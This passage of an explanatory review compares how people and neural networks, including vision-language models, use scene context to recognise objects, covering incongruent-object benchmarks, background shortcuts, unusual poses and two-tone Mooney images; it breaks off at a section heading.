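To benefit from the surrounding scene, people need its parts to be at least roughly in their usual arrangement. The researchers cut photographs into a grid and shuffled every piece except the one containing the object. Shuffling four large pieces did not lower accuracy, probably because each still contained enough of the object's surroundings, but shuffling 16 or 64 pieces did. When the researchers replaced the scene with a pattern that had the same textures but no recognisable things, people did slightly worse than with no surroundings. The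 benefit therefore comes from recognisable contents and their layout, not from general colour and texture.

People also use the scene quickly. Participants did about equally well whether they saw the photograph for 50, 100 or 200 milliseconds. In another experiment, they saw the scene without the object, then the object without the scene. Seeing the scene for even 25 milliseconds helped, and 100 milliseconds helped as much as seeing both together. In everyday life, what people see before they move their eyes could therefore help them recognise what they look at next.

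A mask shown after 50 or 100 milliseconds reduced the benefit of the scene but had no effect on objects shown alone. A mask shown after 200 milliseconds had no effect on either. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that using the scene requires processing that continues after the picture disappears, probably through the brain's feedback connections.

### A network with two views of the picture

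Zhang and colleagues also built a network, CATNet, to use scenes in a similar way. It works as follows:

1. CATNet receives the whole photograph and an enlarged cut-out of the object. The same convolutional network processes both and produces a list of features, **a**ᵢ, for each location *i*.
2. For each view, CATNet gives every location a score based on its features and on what the network has worked out so far. A softmax turns the scores into weights αᵢ.
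3. A second set of numbers, βᵢ, can turn each location up or down. The network sums up the view as Σ βᵢαᵢ**a**ᵢ, so the features of heavily weighted locations count most.
4. A recurrent network, which carries information from one step to the next, combines the two summaries and chooses one of the 55 categories. It then returns to step 2 for another look, up to eight times in training.

CATNet was trained only on ordinary photographs with their full scenes, never on blurred or shuffled surroundings or on people's answers. Even so, averaged over all sizes and conditions, its accuracy was 48% against people's 58% in the experiment on object size, 42% against 47% with blurred scenes, and 41% against 48% with shuffled ones. The conditions that were hard for people were mostly hard for CATNet too, and their accuracies across conditions had correlations of 0.87 to 0.95. People did better than CATNet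 on small objects. The comparison favours CATNet, because it chose from 55 categories while people could type any word.

To test incongruent objects, the researchers cut objects out and pasted them into other photographs. *When Pigs Fly* (Bomatter, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) lists the percentage accuracies for this set. The accuracies for objects alone differ somewhat from those in the size experiment.

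| Object size | Observer | Original scene | Another fitting scene | Wrong scene | Object alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 1° | People | 56.0 | 18.8 | 5.9 | 10.1 |
| | CATNet | 37.5 | 29.2 | 3.6 | 6.1 |
| About 2° | People | 66.8 | 48.6 | 22.3 | 38.9 |
| | CATNet | 53.0 | 46.5 | 10.9 | 22.1 |
| About 4° | People | 78.9 | 66.0 | 38.8 | 62.0 |
| | CATNet | 72.8 | 71.2 | 24.5 | 38.9 |
| About 8° | People | 88.7 | 70.7 | 59.0 | 77.4 |
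| | CATNet | 81.8 | 78.9 | 47.6 | 74.8 |

People and CATNet both recognized objects less accurately in a wrong scene than with no scene, at every object size. But pasting an object into any new scene can make it harder to recognize, because pasting leaves unnatural edges and can make the object too large or small for its surroundings. People named 88.7% of the largest objects in their original scenes but only 70.7% when the objects were pasted into other fitting scenes, which was lower than with no scene. It is therefore better to measure the effect of a wrong scene by comparing objects pasted into wrong scenes with objects pasted into fitting ones. By that measure, a wrong scene lowered people's accuracy by about 12 or 13 percentage points for the smallest and largest objects and 26 or 27 points for those in between.

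### Floating mugs and microwaves in the bathroom

Bomatter and colleagues rendered rooms in three dimensions to avoid the side effects of pasting. They made 15,773 pictures with objects from 36 categories. In some, they broke a single expectation by lifting an object 25 centimetres into the air, moving it to an unlikely place, such as a microwave to a bathroom, or making it two to four times its normal size. Other pictures combined floating with an unlikely place, or replaced the surroundings with plain grey or noise. The team recruited 400 people for each experiment. Participants saw each picture for 200 milliseconds and typed a word.

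Each of the three changes reduced people's accuracy by a similar amount compared with a normal scene. Small floating objects were slightly harder to recognise than small objects with no scene. Combining floating with an unlikely place reduced accuracy the most, and for small objects it fell well below the level with no scene. The effect of size is the most surprising, because larger objects are normally easier to recognise, yet people did worse when an object was enlarged and everything around it stayed the same.

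Bomatter and colleagues tested a new network, CRTNet, on the same pictures. It makes one prediction from the object alone and another from the object and scene together, then combines them as *p* × (object alone) + (1 − *p*) × (object and scene), where *p* is its estimated confidence in the object-only prediction. At *p* = 0.8, the object-only prediction counts four times as much as the other. Like the probability rule, this method lets clear evidence from the object override the scene, but it averages two predictions instead of multiplying probabilities.

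CRTNet was less accurate than people on the rendered rooms, especially with small objects. A normal scene improved its accuracy by 4%, but for small objects every kind of abnormal scene made it less accurate than no scene at all. On the pasted photographs, it was more accurate than people in 15 of the 16 combinations of size and scene, again while choosing from a fixed list. Wrong scenes still lowered its accuracy on the largest objects from 92.9% to 66.4%, a drop of 26.5 points, compared with 29.7 for people. Scenes can also mislead vision-language models.

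Across the conditions in the rendered rooms, CRTNet's accuracy correlated with people's at 0.89, which Bomatter and colleagues present as a sign that the model behaves like people. But a version that used only the cut-out object also reached 0.89, so the correlation can't show that CRTNet uses scenes as people do. Much of it could come from simpler factors, such as small objects being hard for both people and models.

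### Missing a giant toothbrush

People can even miss a large object that they are looking for. Neuroscience News' *In Plain Sight* shows a picture of a bathroom with a normal toothbrush by the sink and a huge blue one on the wall. Most people soon find the normal one but take longer to notice the huge one, although it is much more visible.

*Humans, but Not Deep Neural Networks, Often Miss Giant Targets in Scenes* (Eckstein, Koehler and colleagues, 2017) reports an experiment in which sixty participants read the name of an object and then had one second to look for it in a computer-generated scene, moving their eyes freely. In some scenes the object was three to four times its proper size. Participants missed these giant objects more often than normal ones. Eye tracking showed that even when their gaze landed on or near the object, they missed 24% of the giant ones and 12% of the normal ones,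 so the difference wasn't due to looking in the wrong places.

When Eckstein and colleagues enlarged the whole scene along with the object, participants found it almost every time, so size alone was not the problem. The computer-made objects weren't too hard to recognise either. The researchers showed the giant objects on a plain background to another 105 people, and more than 80% of them could name 30 of the 42. When the analysis included only those 30 objects, participants still missed 29% of the giant ones and 16% of the normal-sized ones.

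Eckstein and colleagues suggest that the brain may use the scene to set a prior probability, like P(*o* | *c*) in the rule above, but for an object's size as well as its identity. A bathroom makes a toothbrush likely and a toothbrush as long as an arm very unlikely. Ignoring things of the wrong size saves time in ordinary rooms, where such things are rare. People can also adjust, since the disadvantage for giant objects shrank in the last of the experiment's five blocks.

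Unlike people, three networks of the time, which find objects in a picture and give each a probability, didn't do worse when the object was too large. But one of them gave a probability of 0.5 that a computer keyboard near someone's hand was a mobile phone, although the keyboard was far too big to be one. Sixty other people who saw this and similar pictures for one second rarely made such mistakes. The researchers had picked these pictures because the network got them wrong, so they can't be used to estimate how often it makes such mistakes. But they show how expectations about size can prevent some errors, even though the same expectations make people miss the toothbrush.

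## How machines depend on the surrounding scene

People's expectations about a bathroom help them find a toothbrush there but make them miss a giant one. Models also learn associations between objects and scenes from photographs, because training strengthens any features that help predict the label, including those in the background. If most photographs labelled "cow" contain grass, a network learns to treat grass as evidence of a cow.

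Suppose a collection contains only cows and camels, with 95% of the cows on grass and 95% of the camels on sand. A model that uses only the ground would be right 95% of the time, both on the training photographs and on new ones from the same source. It would score the same as a model that recognises 95% of the animals. If testers placed each animal on grass or sand at random, the first model's accuracy would fall to 50%. If they swapped grass and sand in every photograph, it would fall to 5%. Real models use the animal as well as the ground, so their accuracy falls less.

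The rule for combining object and scene evidence gives weight to the scene, so using the background is not a mistake in itself. It becomes a mistake when objects and backgrounds are paired differently in the test than in training, because the model still relies on the old pairings. Researchers call this reliance a shortcut.

People may find it easier than machines to separate an object from its scene. Katti, Peelen and Arun (2019), in *Machine vision benefits from human contextual expectations*, point out that people often see roads without cars, while training photographs usually show objects and their surroundings together. They showed people scenes without cars or pedestrians and asked how likely each was to appear, where, and at what size. People's answers agreed closely, so a program could learn to predict them for new scenes. Adding these predictions to the outputs of two older networks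 raised detection accuracy by nearly 4 percentage points for cars and by 1.4 and 3.7 points for people. The networks had therefore not captured all the useful information in the scenes.

### Familiar animals in new places

*Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018) reports that a commercial image-labelling service gave the label "cow" a confidence of 0.99 for a cow in an Alpine pasture. For cows on a beach, the service's top five labels included "water" and "seashore" but not "cow".

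The researchers measured the problem with camera traps, fixed cameras that take pictures when something warm or moving passes. The background at each camera hardly changes, and no photographer chooses the view. They collected 57,868 pictures from 20 places in the American Southwest and trained a network on pictures from ten of them. They then tested it on pictures taken at those ten places on other days and at nine new places.

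The network got 19.1% of the animals wrong at the familiar places and 41.0% at the new ones. Cropping the pictures to the animal reduced the errors to 8.1% and 19.6%. Removing most of the background nearly halved the gap, from 21.9 points to 11.5, but the network still made more than twice as many errors at the new places. The rest of the gap may come from things that cropping leaves in, such as the lighting, the camera's angle and the strip of background around the animal. The overall mix of species was similar at the familiar and new places, so it probably isn't the cause.

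Moving a classifier to another region can be worse because it also brings new species. In *Efficient Pipeline for Camera Trap Image Review*, Beery, Morris and Yang (2019) propose running a general detector that finds animals of any kind, then training a classifier on a small set of labelled local pictures.

### Swapping the background

Camera traps can't show how much of the loss is due to the background alone. In *Noise or Signal*, Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) therefore cut objects out of ImageNet photographs and pasted them onto other backgrounds. They used nine broad categories, such as dogs, birds and insects, so random guessing would get 11% right. Networks trained only on backgrounds, with the objects removed, got about 40% to 50% right.

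Pasting an object onto a new background can itself make it harder to recognise, so Xiao and colleagues compared random backgrounds with backgrounds taken from other pictures of the object's category. Networks trained on ImageNet were 6 to 14 points less accurate on the random ones. A ResNet-50 scored 96.2% on the original pictures, 82.3% on backgrounds of the same category and 76.3% on random ones. Most of its drop in accuracy therefore came with the pasting itself, and only 6 points came from the category of the background.

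The researchers also looked for the worst background for each object. For 87.5% of the objects, they found at least one background that made a network predict the background's category. This figure reflects the worst of many backgrounds tried with each object, so it is a poor guide to how often an ordinary change of scene would fool a network.

Training networks on randomly paired objects and backgrounds made them rely less on the background. It raised their accuracy on images with random backgrounds by 17.3 points but lowered it somewhat on ordinary photographs, where the background is a useful clue. More accurate networks also lost less accuracy when backgrounds changed, even though they could get more information from backgrounds.

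In *Depth in convolutional neural networks solves scene segmentation*, Seijdel, Tsakmakidis and colleagues (2020) tested people and networks on similar images of objects on a white background, in a fitting scene or in an unfitting one. Forty people saw each image for 32 milliseconds, followed by a mask. They did best on white and worst in unfitting scenes. Networks with 6 to 152 layers also did worst in unfitting scenes, but the difference was smaller in deeper networks. Unlike people, the networks did at least as well in fitting scenes as on white. The objects shown to the networks were larger and always centred, so the results are better suited to comparing patterns across backgrounds than levels of accuracy.

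### Photographs taken to break the pairing

Pictures with pasted-in objects look unnatural, so Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019) had people photograph real objects at home for *ObjectNet*. An app gave each of 5,982 workers a randomly chosen room, object rotation and camera viewpoint, from four rooms, 50 rotations and three viewpoints. The dataset has 50,000 pictures in 313 categories, 113 of which are also in ImageNet.

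On the shared categories, six leading networks from 2012 to 2018 scored 40 to 45 percentage points lower than on ImageNet. ResNet-152, a deeper relative of ResNet-50, got 29% right. Seven people got around 95% in a preliminary test, but they had to say which objects were in the picture, which is a slightly different task.

The background was only one of the causes. ResNet-152's accuracy differed between the best and worst settings by about 15 points for room, 20 for rotation and 15 for viewpoint. These figures probably overestimate each effect, because Barbu and colleagues ranked the settings separately for each category before averaging, and chance alone would then produce some difference between best and worst.

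Later models have closed most of the gap. *Perception Encoder* (Bolya, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports that an intermediate version of its model, trained on captioned images, scored 85.8% on ObjectNet's ImageNet categories without training on ObjectNet. Further training on videos with their titles and descriptions raised this to 87.1%. Before the video training, the model scored 83.3% on ImageNet itself, although that test has many more categories. Good models therefore no longer typically lose much accuracy on ObjectNet. ObjectNet's scenes are also fairly mild tests of context, since a kettle in a bedroom is much less strange than a cow at sea.

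### How far the background can stray

A benchmark from November 2026 varies the mismatch by degrees. For ImageNet-OOC1k, Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026), in *How Far Is Too Far?*, removed the objects from 1,137 ImageNet photographs, filled the holes with a program that invents matching background, and pasted in other objects. They measured how far each new object was from the original one using the weights in the last layer of trained networks. Each label has its own list of weights there, and the distance between labels *i* and *j* is

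D(*i*, *j*) = 1 − (**u**ᵢ · **u**ⱼ) / (‖**u**ᵢ‖ ‖**u**ⱼ‖)

where **u**ᵢ and **u**ⱼ are the two lists. The distance is 0 when the lists point in the same direction and grows as they diverge. The researchers standardised the distances from ten networks and averaged them. By this measure, a hen pasted where another bird had been is a near match, and a television there is a distant one.

All 35 models did worse as the distance grew, losing 9 to 19 points between the nearest and the most distant objects. They included convolutional networks, vision transformers and CLIP, which learns from captions, so that kind of training did not remove the effect. Six representative models named the missing object from the background alone 13.3% of the time on average, compared with 0.1% for a random guess among 1,000 labels.

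The steady decline depends on how the researchers define distance. When they measured it between word meanings or positions in WordNet, the curves looked different. The result therefore reflects what networks treat as alike, which may not match what people would find out of place. Some backgrounds, more often human environments than natural ones, even made distant objects easier to recognise.

The researchers also found that one vision transformer sometimes gave the wrong final answer even when many patches still pointed to the right object. A method that went back to the patches raised accuracy by up to 5.7 points on the pictures used to develop it. But most of the decline came from pictures where few patches pointed to the object at all.

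### Asking about objects that don't fit

A vision-language model can miss an object that is unexpected in a scene, or report an expected one that is absent. *ORIC* (Li, Ling and colleagues, 2025) tests for both errors. In one example, GPT-5 found the mouse in a picture of an office but missed a prominent train. In another, it reported a ball on a baseball field that had none.

The pilot used 50 questions from POPE, an existing benchmark that asks whether a named object is in a picture. Each new question kept the picture and the correct answer but named a different object. For a picture of a baseball field, "Is there a baseball bat?" became "Is there a vehicle?", and both answers were yes. For a picture of a field with a cow, a question about a truck became one about a sheep, which is more likely in that scene, and both answers were no.

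The researchers scored the answers with F1, which for "yes" combines the share of "yes" answers that are right with the share of present objects that the model reports. They averaged the F1 scores for "yes" and "no", so random guessing would score about 50. Four models scored 96 to 100 on the original questions and about 60 on the changed ones. With only 50 questions, a score of 60 could be off by more than ten points, but the drop is much larger.

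For the full benchmark, ORIC-Bench, the team automated the choice of objects and wrote 2,000 questions, half with the answer yes:

- **Present objects:** A program ranks the labelled objects in a picture by area and takes candidates from the smaller half. GPT-5 then receives only the names of the larger objects and judges whether each candidate would be there. The program picks from those that GPT-5 wrongly rules out.
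- **Absent objects:** A program finds the most similar other picture in the collection. CLIP scores how well the name of each absent object matches that similar picture, and the program picks the objects with the highest scores.

Qwen3-VL-8B, a fairly small model with freely available weights, scored highest, with an F1 of 79.55. GPT-5 scored 78.61. They had scored 88.03 and 88.56 on POPE, so their scores fell by 8 to 10 points, a much smaller drop than in the pilot. Qwen3-VL missed about 25% of the objects that were present and reported about 15% of those that were absent. Both models date from 2025, and the leading models of late 2026 may do better.

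### Whether size explains the drop

Because the pictures stayed the same in the pilot, Li and colleagues conclude that the cause must be the mismatch between object and scene. But asking about a different object also changes which part of the picture matters. A vehicle behind a baseball field may be smaller, blurrier or more hidden than the bat. The full benchmark adds to this problem by choosing objects that are present from the smaller half.

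The researchers compared objects of similar size. The table shows the percentage of present objects that each model reported and the mix of object sizes in each benchmark.

| Object size | Share of POPE | Share of ORIC-Bench | GPT-5, POPE | GPT-5, ORIC-Bench | Qwen3-VL, POPE | Qwen3-VL, ORIC-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 27.6 | 44.8 | 78.2 | 67.9 | 80.0 | 70.0 |
| Medium | 34.9 | 41.2 | 88.5 | 71.7 | 89.7 | 77.7 |
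| Large | 37.4 | 14.0 | 94.3 | 84.3 | 96.4 | 85.2 |

Both models did worse on ORIC-Bench than on POPE at every size, so size can't explain the whole drop. GPT-5 reported about 88% of the objects on POPE and about 72% on ORIC-Bench. With ORIC-Bench's mix of sizes and its POPE accuracy at each size, it would have reported about 85%. By this rough estimate from the table, the mix of sizes accounts for about 3 of the 16 points GPT-5 lost, and about 3 of the 14 Qwen3-VL lost. The true share could be larger, because the ORIC-Bench objects may be smaller within each size group, and the medium group alone covers a sixteenfold range of areas.

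The results for absent objects are more convincing, since an absent object has no size in the picture. When the researchers picked absent objects at random, GPT-5 correctly answered no 96.1% of the time. When they picked plausible ones, the rate fell to 84.5%. Qwen3-VL's rate fell from 97.2% to 83.9%. Part of the drop could still come from confusion between similar things, such as a sheep and a cow, rather than from an expectation about the scene.

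ORIC-Bench has no human accuracy to compare with these scores, so it is unknown whether people would do better. In Biederman and colleagues' experiment, people also missed objects much more often when the objects broke a scene's rules. ORIC-Bench's creators checked 300 questions by hand and found six faulty ones, but they rated 125 of the others as only borderline cases of mismatch. They also had people label 200 questions and scored Qwen3-VL against those answers, which gave an F1 of 78.63. Faulty labels are therefore unlikely to explain most of the model's errors.

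### Training on 600 mismatched examples

Li and colleagues also tried to fix the problem by training Qwen3-VL on 600 questions made in the same way from other pictures. The model answered each question eight times, writing out its reasoning each time. An answer earned one point for being correct and one for following the required format. Training then made answers that scored above the average of the eight more likely, and those below it less likely.

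Training raised the model's F1 from 79.55 to 82.79, mostly because the model got better at rejecting plausible objects that were absent. Its accuracy on absent objects rose from 84.7% to 89.8%. The share of present objects that it reported rose only from 74.6% to 75.9%, so it still missed nearly a quarter of them.

Some of this carried over to other tests. On 200 questions from AMBER, a benchmark about objects and their properties, F1 rose from 87.5 to 90.5, but on 200 questions about illusions and figures it hardly changed. The researchers compared the trained model to the original, with and without a prompt to reason step by step. Comparing it with a model trained on 600 ordinary questions would show whether the mismatched examples mattered or whether any practice with such questions would have helped.

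### Changing the object in the same place

Replacing an object where it stands is a better way to separate the effect of the scene from the effects of the object's size and position. In *Common Objects Out of Context (COOCo)*, Merlo, Takmaz and colleagues (2025) used an image generator to replace objects, such as a laptop on an office desk, with others of similar real-world size that varied in how related they were to the scene. They estimated relatedness from how similarly people use the words for the object and the scene. Their 18,395 pictures include some in which a new laptop replaces the old one, to check the effects of editing.

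Six vision-language models were asked to name the object in a marked area of an image. They were right about 80% of the time, both for the original object and for a new object of the same kind, so editing alone did little harm. Accuracy fell to about 50% for objects of a different kind that were closely related to the scene, and to about 40% for less related ones. The first drop occurred even though the new objects suited the scene, possibly because they were harder to draw or name than laptops and other common objects. Only the second drop, of about 10 points, can be attributed to how well the object fits the scene.

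The models' use of the scene is clearer when the object is hard to see. When Merlo and colleagues covered the object with moderate noise, accuracy fell to about 50% for original objects and replacements of the same kind, but to almost zero for all other replacements. The models were apparently predicting objects that fit the scene. When noise covered the surroundings instead, the models named poorly fitting objects more accurately as the noise grew stronger. People also rely more on the scene when an object is hard to make out.

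The researchers then examined one small model, LLaVA-OneVision-0.5B, more closely, using both the edited images and unedited photographs of real objects in real rooms. On both sets, the model's attention weights were higher for objects that fitted the scene poorly than for those that fitted well, so editing cannot be the cause. The model therefore processed out-of-place objects differently, even when it then named them wrongly.

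### Working out the scene from one object

Models can also infer a scene from an object. Vilas, Schaumlöffel and Roig (2026), in *Contextual Inference from Single Objects in Vision-Language Models*, replaced everything around an object with grey and asked two models which of eight kinds of scene the object came from. They tested 2,392 combinations of object and scene. With the whole picture, LLaVA 1.5 got 96.2% right and InternVL3.5 got 97.0%. With only the object, they got 58.6% and 53.4%, well above the 12.5% expected from guessing.

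Many of the errors were reasonable, because the same lamp could stand in a bedroom or a living room. When the researchers accepted any scene in which the object appeared in their collection, both models scored about 85%. The models correctly identified 94% and 85% of the scenes as indoor or outdoor. Even when they misnamed the object, they picked the right scene 42% and 31% of the time, so recognizing the scene did not depend entirely on naming the object.

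When the background was removed, LLaVA's accuracy at naming the objects rose from 62% to 71%, while InternVL's fell from 91% to 76%. The answer options may explain some of InternVL's drop. Each question offered the correct object and seven others, one typical of each of the other kinds of scene. A model that recognised a kitchen could often answer correctly by choosing the only kitchen object on the list, without identifying the object itself.

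## When recognition needs longer viewing or prior knowledge

Most experiments that compare people with machines show people each picture only briefly. Outside the laboratory, someone who can't make out an object can keep looking, or may remember having seen it before. Recognizing the object in either way may depend on signals that travel from later stages of the visual system back to earlier ones.

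### One pass or several

Most image networks work out their answer in a single forward pass, from the first layer to the last. In the simplest case, if **h**ᵢ is the list of numbers in layer *i*, then

**h**ᵢ = *f*(**W**ᵢ**h**ᵢ₋₁)

where **W**ᵢ contains the layer's weights and *f* is a simple function, such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero. The network does the same amount of computation for a hard picture as for an easy one, and the results in a late layer can't change those in an early one.

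In **feedback processing**, each stage also receives signals from the stage after it:

**h**ᵢ(*t*) = *f*(**W**ᵢ**h**ᵢ₋₁(*t*) + **V**ᵢ**h**ᵢ₊₁(*t* − 1))

Here *t* counts the steps, and **V**ᵢ contains the weights of the backward connections. If a late stage's output slightly favours "cowboy" after the first step, its feedback can strengthen early responses to edges that could belong to a hat and weaken responses to the edges of a shadow. The late stage receives clearer evidence at the next step.

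The brain needs time to recognize objects. *Deep neural networks and visuo-semantic models explain complementary components of human ventral-stream representational dynamics* describes brain recordings consistent with a forward sweep of activity in roughly the first 120 milliseconds, followed by possible feedback to intermediate visual areas at around 150 milliseconds.

A network without feedback can do the same calculations as one with feedback. For example, a programmer can replace a loop that runs four times with a longer network that uses the same weights four times. High accuracy on hard pictures is therefore not evidence that a model has feedback connections. The distinction is even less clear in vision-language models, where the image network usually processes the picture once, but the language model can reuse the resulting vectors for every word it writes.

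### Objects in unusual poses

Objects in unusual poses, such as an upside-down lawn mower, are a good test of whether longer viewing helps, because all the information is there but the view is unfamiliar. In *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses*, Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues (2025) used three-dimensional computer models of 51 kinds of object, shown without a background to remove clues from the scene. They rendered each object upright and in 180 random rotations, and ran the rotated pictures through Noisy Student, one of the two networks that beat people on average in the 2021 comparison. For each object, they kept one rotation that the network recognised, and for 45 of the objects they also kept one that it got wrong.

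People and models chose between two names for each picture. The wrong name came from Noisy Student's predictions, so the choice for a folding chair might be "folding chair" or "shovel". Twelve people saw the pictures for 40 milliseconds and another twelve for 150, followed by a mask. Participants then saw the same pictures with no time limit and took two seconds on average to answer. The table gives accuracy in percent, with chance at 50.

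| Observer | Upright | Rotated |
|---|---|---|
| People, no time limit | 98.0 | 98.9 |
| People, 150 milliseconds | 98.0 | 88.4 |
| People, 40 milliseconds | 90.2 | 69.8 |
| Five image networks, average | 99.6 | 67.1 |
| SWAG, the best of the five | 100 | 70.1 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 92.2 | 45.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94.1 | 62.5 |
| GPT-4 (vision preview) | 100 | 79.7 |
| SigLIP, a successor to CLIP | 98.0 | 84.0 |
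| GPT-4o | 100 | 84.8 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 98.0 | 96.6 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 100 | 97.7 |

With unlimited time, people recognised rotated objects as well as upright ones. With 40 milliseconds, their accuracy on rotated objects fell to about the level of the image networks. Accuracy understates the drop in recognition because half of all guesses are right. If people either recognised an object or guessed at random, they recognised about 98% of the rotated objects with unlimited time, 77% at 150 milliseconds and 40% at 40 milliseconds.

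The choice of pictures put the networks at a disadvantage. Noisy Student had failed on nearly half of the rotated pictures, although in an earlier study it failed on only 14.5% of random poses. The five networks averaged 80.0% on the poses Noisy Student got right and 54.2% on those it got wrong. Weighting these scores by the 14.5% failure rate gives roughly 76%, above the score of people who had 40 milliseconds. The networks therefore matched those people closely partly because of how the researchers chose the pictures. People with unlimited time would still lead with a different mix of these poses, since they were almost always right on both sets.

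Even when their accuracy was similar, people and networks tended to get different pictures wrong, and the networks tended to fail on the same pictures as each other. All five networks mistook a stretcher for a matchstick, perhaps because its thin legs look like matches, but three of the four people who saw it for 40 milliseconds got it right. The networks recognized a jellyfish that could pass for a lampshade, but three of four people got it wrong. Ollikka and colleagues think that people with little time rely on an object's overall structure, while networks rely on its details. These examples fit that idea, but the researchers did not vary structure and detail separately.

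The two Gemini models nearly matched people who had unlimited time. Ollikka and colleagues suggest that vision-language models may benefit from having the two names when they process the picture, because they can check how well each one fits. But Claude and GPT-4o also had the names and did worse. Gemini's training data may also have included more rotated objects, or these same objects, which were available online. Google has published too little about the models to settle this. The vision-language models in the table all date from 2024 or earlier, so their scores are weak evidence about the leading models of late 2026.

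### Why longer viewing helps

People need more time to recognize objects from unusual views. As Ollikka and colleagues recount, Pierre Jolicoeur found in 1985 that the further a drawing of an everyday object was turned from upright, the longer people took to name it. Feedback could explain the delay, but so could other processes.

Longer viewing may also help because evidence builds up gradually. The signals from the eye are noisy, and fine details reach the brain's visual areas later than coarse ones, so a viewer who gets more time collects more evidence, even if all of it flows forwards. A mask after 40 milliseconds may cut off this evidence as well as any feedback. Gradual build-up and feedback are compatible explanations, since feedback loops are one way for the brain to accumulate evidence.

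Eye movements could help too, because they bring different parts of the object into sharp view. They can't explain the rise from 69.8% to 88.4% between 40 and 150 milliseconds, which is too short to look around, but they could explain some of the further rise to 98.9% without a time limit. Some of that further rise could also have occurred because people saw the two names together with the picture instead of afterwards, or because they had already seen every picture once. Ollikka and colleagues expect the earlier viewing to have had a negligible effect, because the task was so easy without a time limit.

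The experiment therefore shows that people need more than 40 milliseconds of undisturbed processing to recognise many rotated objects. Earlier research suggests that masks disrupt feedback, so feedback is a plausible reason, but this experiment didn't measure it. Gemini's scores also don't show that a model needs brain-like feedback to do well.

### How two-tone images work

A second way to study feedback is to keep the picture and the viewing time the same and change only what the viewer knows. **Two-tone images**, also called Mooney images after the psychologist Craig Mooney, make this possible. Mooney coloured his by hand in the 1950s. Reining, Matthies and colleagues (2026), in *MooneyMaker*, describe how a computer makes them:

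1. The program converts a photograph to shades of grey, with each pixel a number from 0 (black) to 255 (white).
2. It blurs the picture by replacing each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours, in which nearer pixels count more. This removes texture and fine detail.
3. It picks a threshold, for example the average brightness of the blurred picture.
4. It turns every pixel above the threshold white and every pixel below it black.

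Some of the borders between black and white in the thresholded image are outlines of objects, and others are edges of shadows. An object's outline is missing wherever the object and its background fell on the same side of the threshold. A first-time viewer can't tell which borders belong together and often sees only blotches. After seeing the original photograph, the same viewer may see a cow in the blotches at once. According to *Neural dynamics of visual ambiguity resolution by perceptual prior*, this effect can last for days, months or even a lifetime.

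The probability rule for combining an object with its scene also applies here. The photograph makes one interpretation of the blotches far more probable. The blotches themselves haven't changed, so any difference in how people see the picture must come from what they have learned.

The effect is less dependable than the best-known examples suggest. Reining and colleagues made two-tone versions of 54 photographs with five methods and showed them to 30 students for 1.5 seconds each. The students typed what they saw, watched each picture fade into its original and back, and then repeated the test. Their answers were closer to the correct labels the second time for all five methods. They improved most on pictures from two methods that choose the blur and threshold to disrupt the photograph's edges as much as possible. Yet even after seeing the originals, they did worse on these pictures than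 they had on the others beforehand. Researchers who want a strong effect usually select pictures that are hard to recognize at first and easy afterwards, so their results don't apply to every two-tone image.

### Children and adults

Milne, Lisi and colleagues (2024), in *Perceptual reorganization from prior knowledge emerges late in childhood*, tested whether children can use the original photograph as adults do. They showed 20 two-tone images to 13 adults and 72 children aged about 4 to 12. In each trial, participants first tried to name a two-tone image, with no time limit. The grey photograph then appeared in the same place, and they named that too. Over three seconds, the photograph changed back into the two-tone image, and participants touched two features on it, such as a cowboy's hat and a horse's ear.

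After people have seen the photograph, asking them to touch part of the blotchy image is a better test than asking them to name what it shows. Anyone who has just seen the photograph of a cowboy can say "cowboy", but to find the hat they have to make sense of the blotches or remember where the hat was.

Before seeing the photographs, 4- to 5-year-olds named 26% of the two-tone images and adults named 63%. The photographs were easy at every age, and the researchers left out any that a child had misnamed. To measure how much the photographs helped, they compared the two-tone images each participant had named at first sight with those the participant had not. If a photograph makes a two-tone image fully recognisable, people should find the features equally well in both sets.

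Adults did, but the 4- to 5-year-olds did much worse on the images they had failed to name, although they had seen the photographs seconds earlier. The 7- to 9-year-olds were in between, and the 10- to 12-year-olds were similar to adults. A second measure, the distance between the points touched on the two versions, showed the same trend with age but no clear difference between any two age groups.

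The youngest children's mistakes followed a pattern. When looking for the hat, many touched a hat-shaped blotch elsewhere in the picture, far from where the hat had just been. Adults never made this mistake on the eight features that had such a lookalike. The children seem to have searched for a matching local shape without using the photograph to organise the whole picture.

This could be because the brain's feedback connections keep developing throughout childhood. Young children may also have less flexible knowledge of what objects look like, or may not fully understand that the photograph and the blotches show the same thing. Experience with pictures seems to matter as well. Milne and colleagues cite a study in which adults from an isolated community with few pictures gained less from seeing the originals than American adults did. Those adults' brains were fully developed, so brain development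 can't be the only factor.

### Three networks that had trained on the originals

Milne and colleagues also tested three networks trained on ImageNet. AlexNet, which Krizhevsky and colleagues introduced in 2012, has few layers and no feedback. CORnet-S also has few layers but sends signals back within some of its stages. NASNet-Large is much deeper and has no feedback.

The researchers made two-tone versions of 20 photographs from the networks' training set and compared them with 19 two-tone images whose originals the networks had never processed. None of the three networks did better on the first set than on the second. The sets were about equally hard for adults, who named 63% of the first and 61% of the second before seeing the originals, and 89% and 94% afterwards. NASNet reached about the level of 4- to 5-year-olds, CORnet-S came close to that level, and AlexNet named none of the images.

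NASNet was also more confident of the correct answer on the images that the youngest children found easier, with a correlation of 0.84. This suggests the same images are hard for both, though not necessarily for the same reason. NASNet did best of the networks and has no feedback connections, but this is little evidence about the value of feedback because the networks differ in many other ways.

Training on a photograph is very different from having just seen it. Each photograph is one of about 1.3 million in the training set, and training doesn't require the network to record where the hat was. A participant in the experiment saw the right photograph seconds earlier, in the same position, and watched it turn into the two-tone image. The closest human equivalent to the network's test would be to show someone a two-tone version of one picture from a huge collection they had leafed through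 long before.

The three networks also could not receive the photograph as a hint, because they process one picture at a time and keep nothing from the last one. Milne and colleagues acknowledge that they could not test the effect of such a hint. Their result shows that ordinary training on a photograph doesn't make its two-tone version easier for these networks, but it doesn't show whether a model given the photograph as a hint would benefit.

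### Where the brain keeps what it has learned

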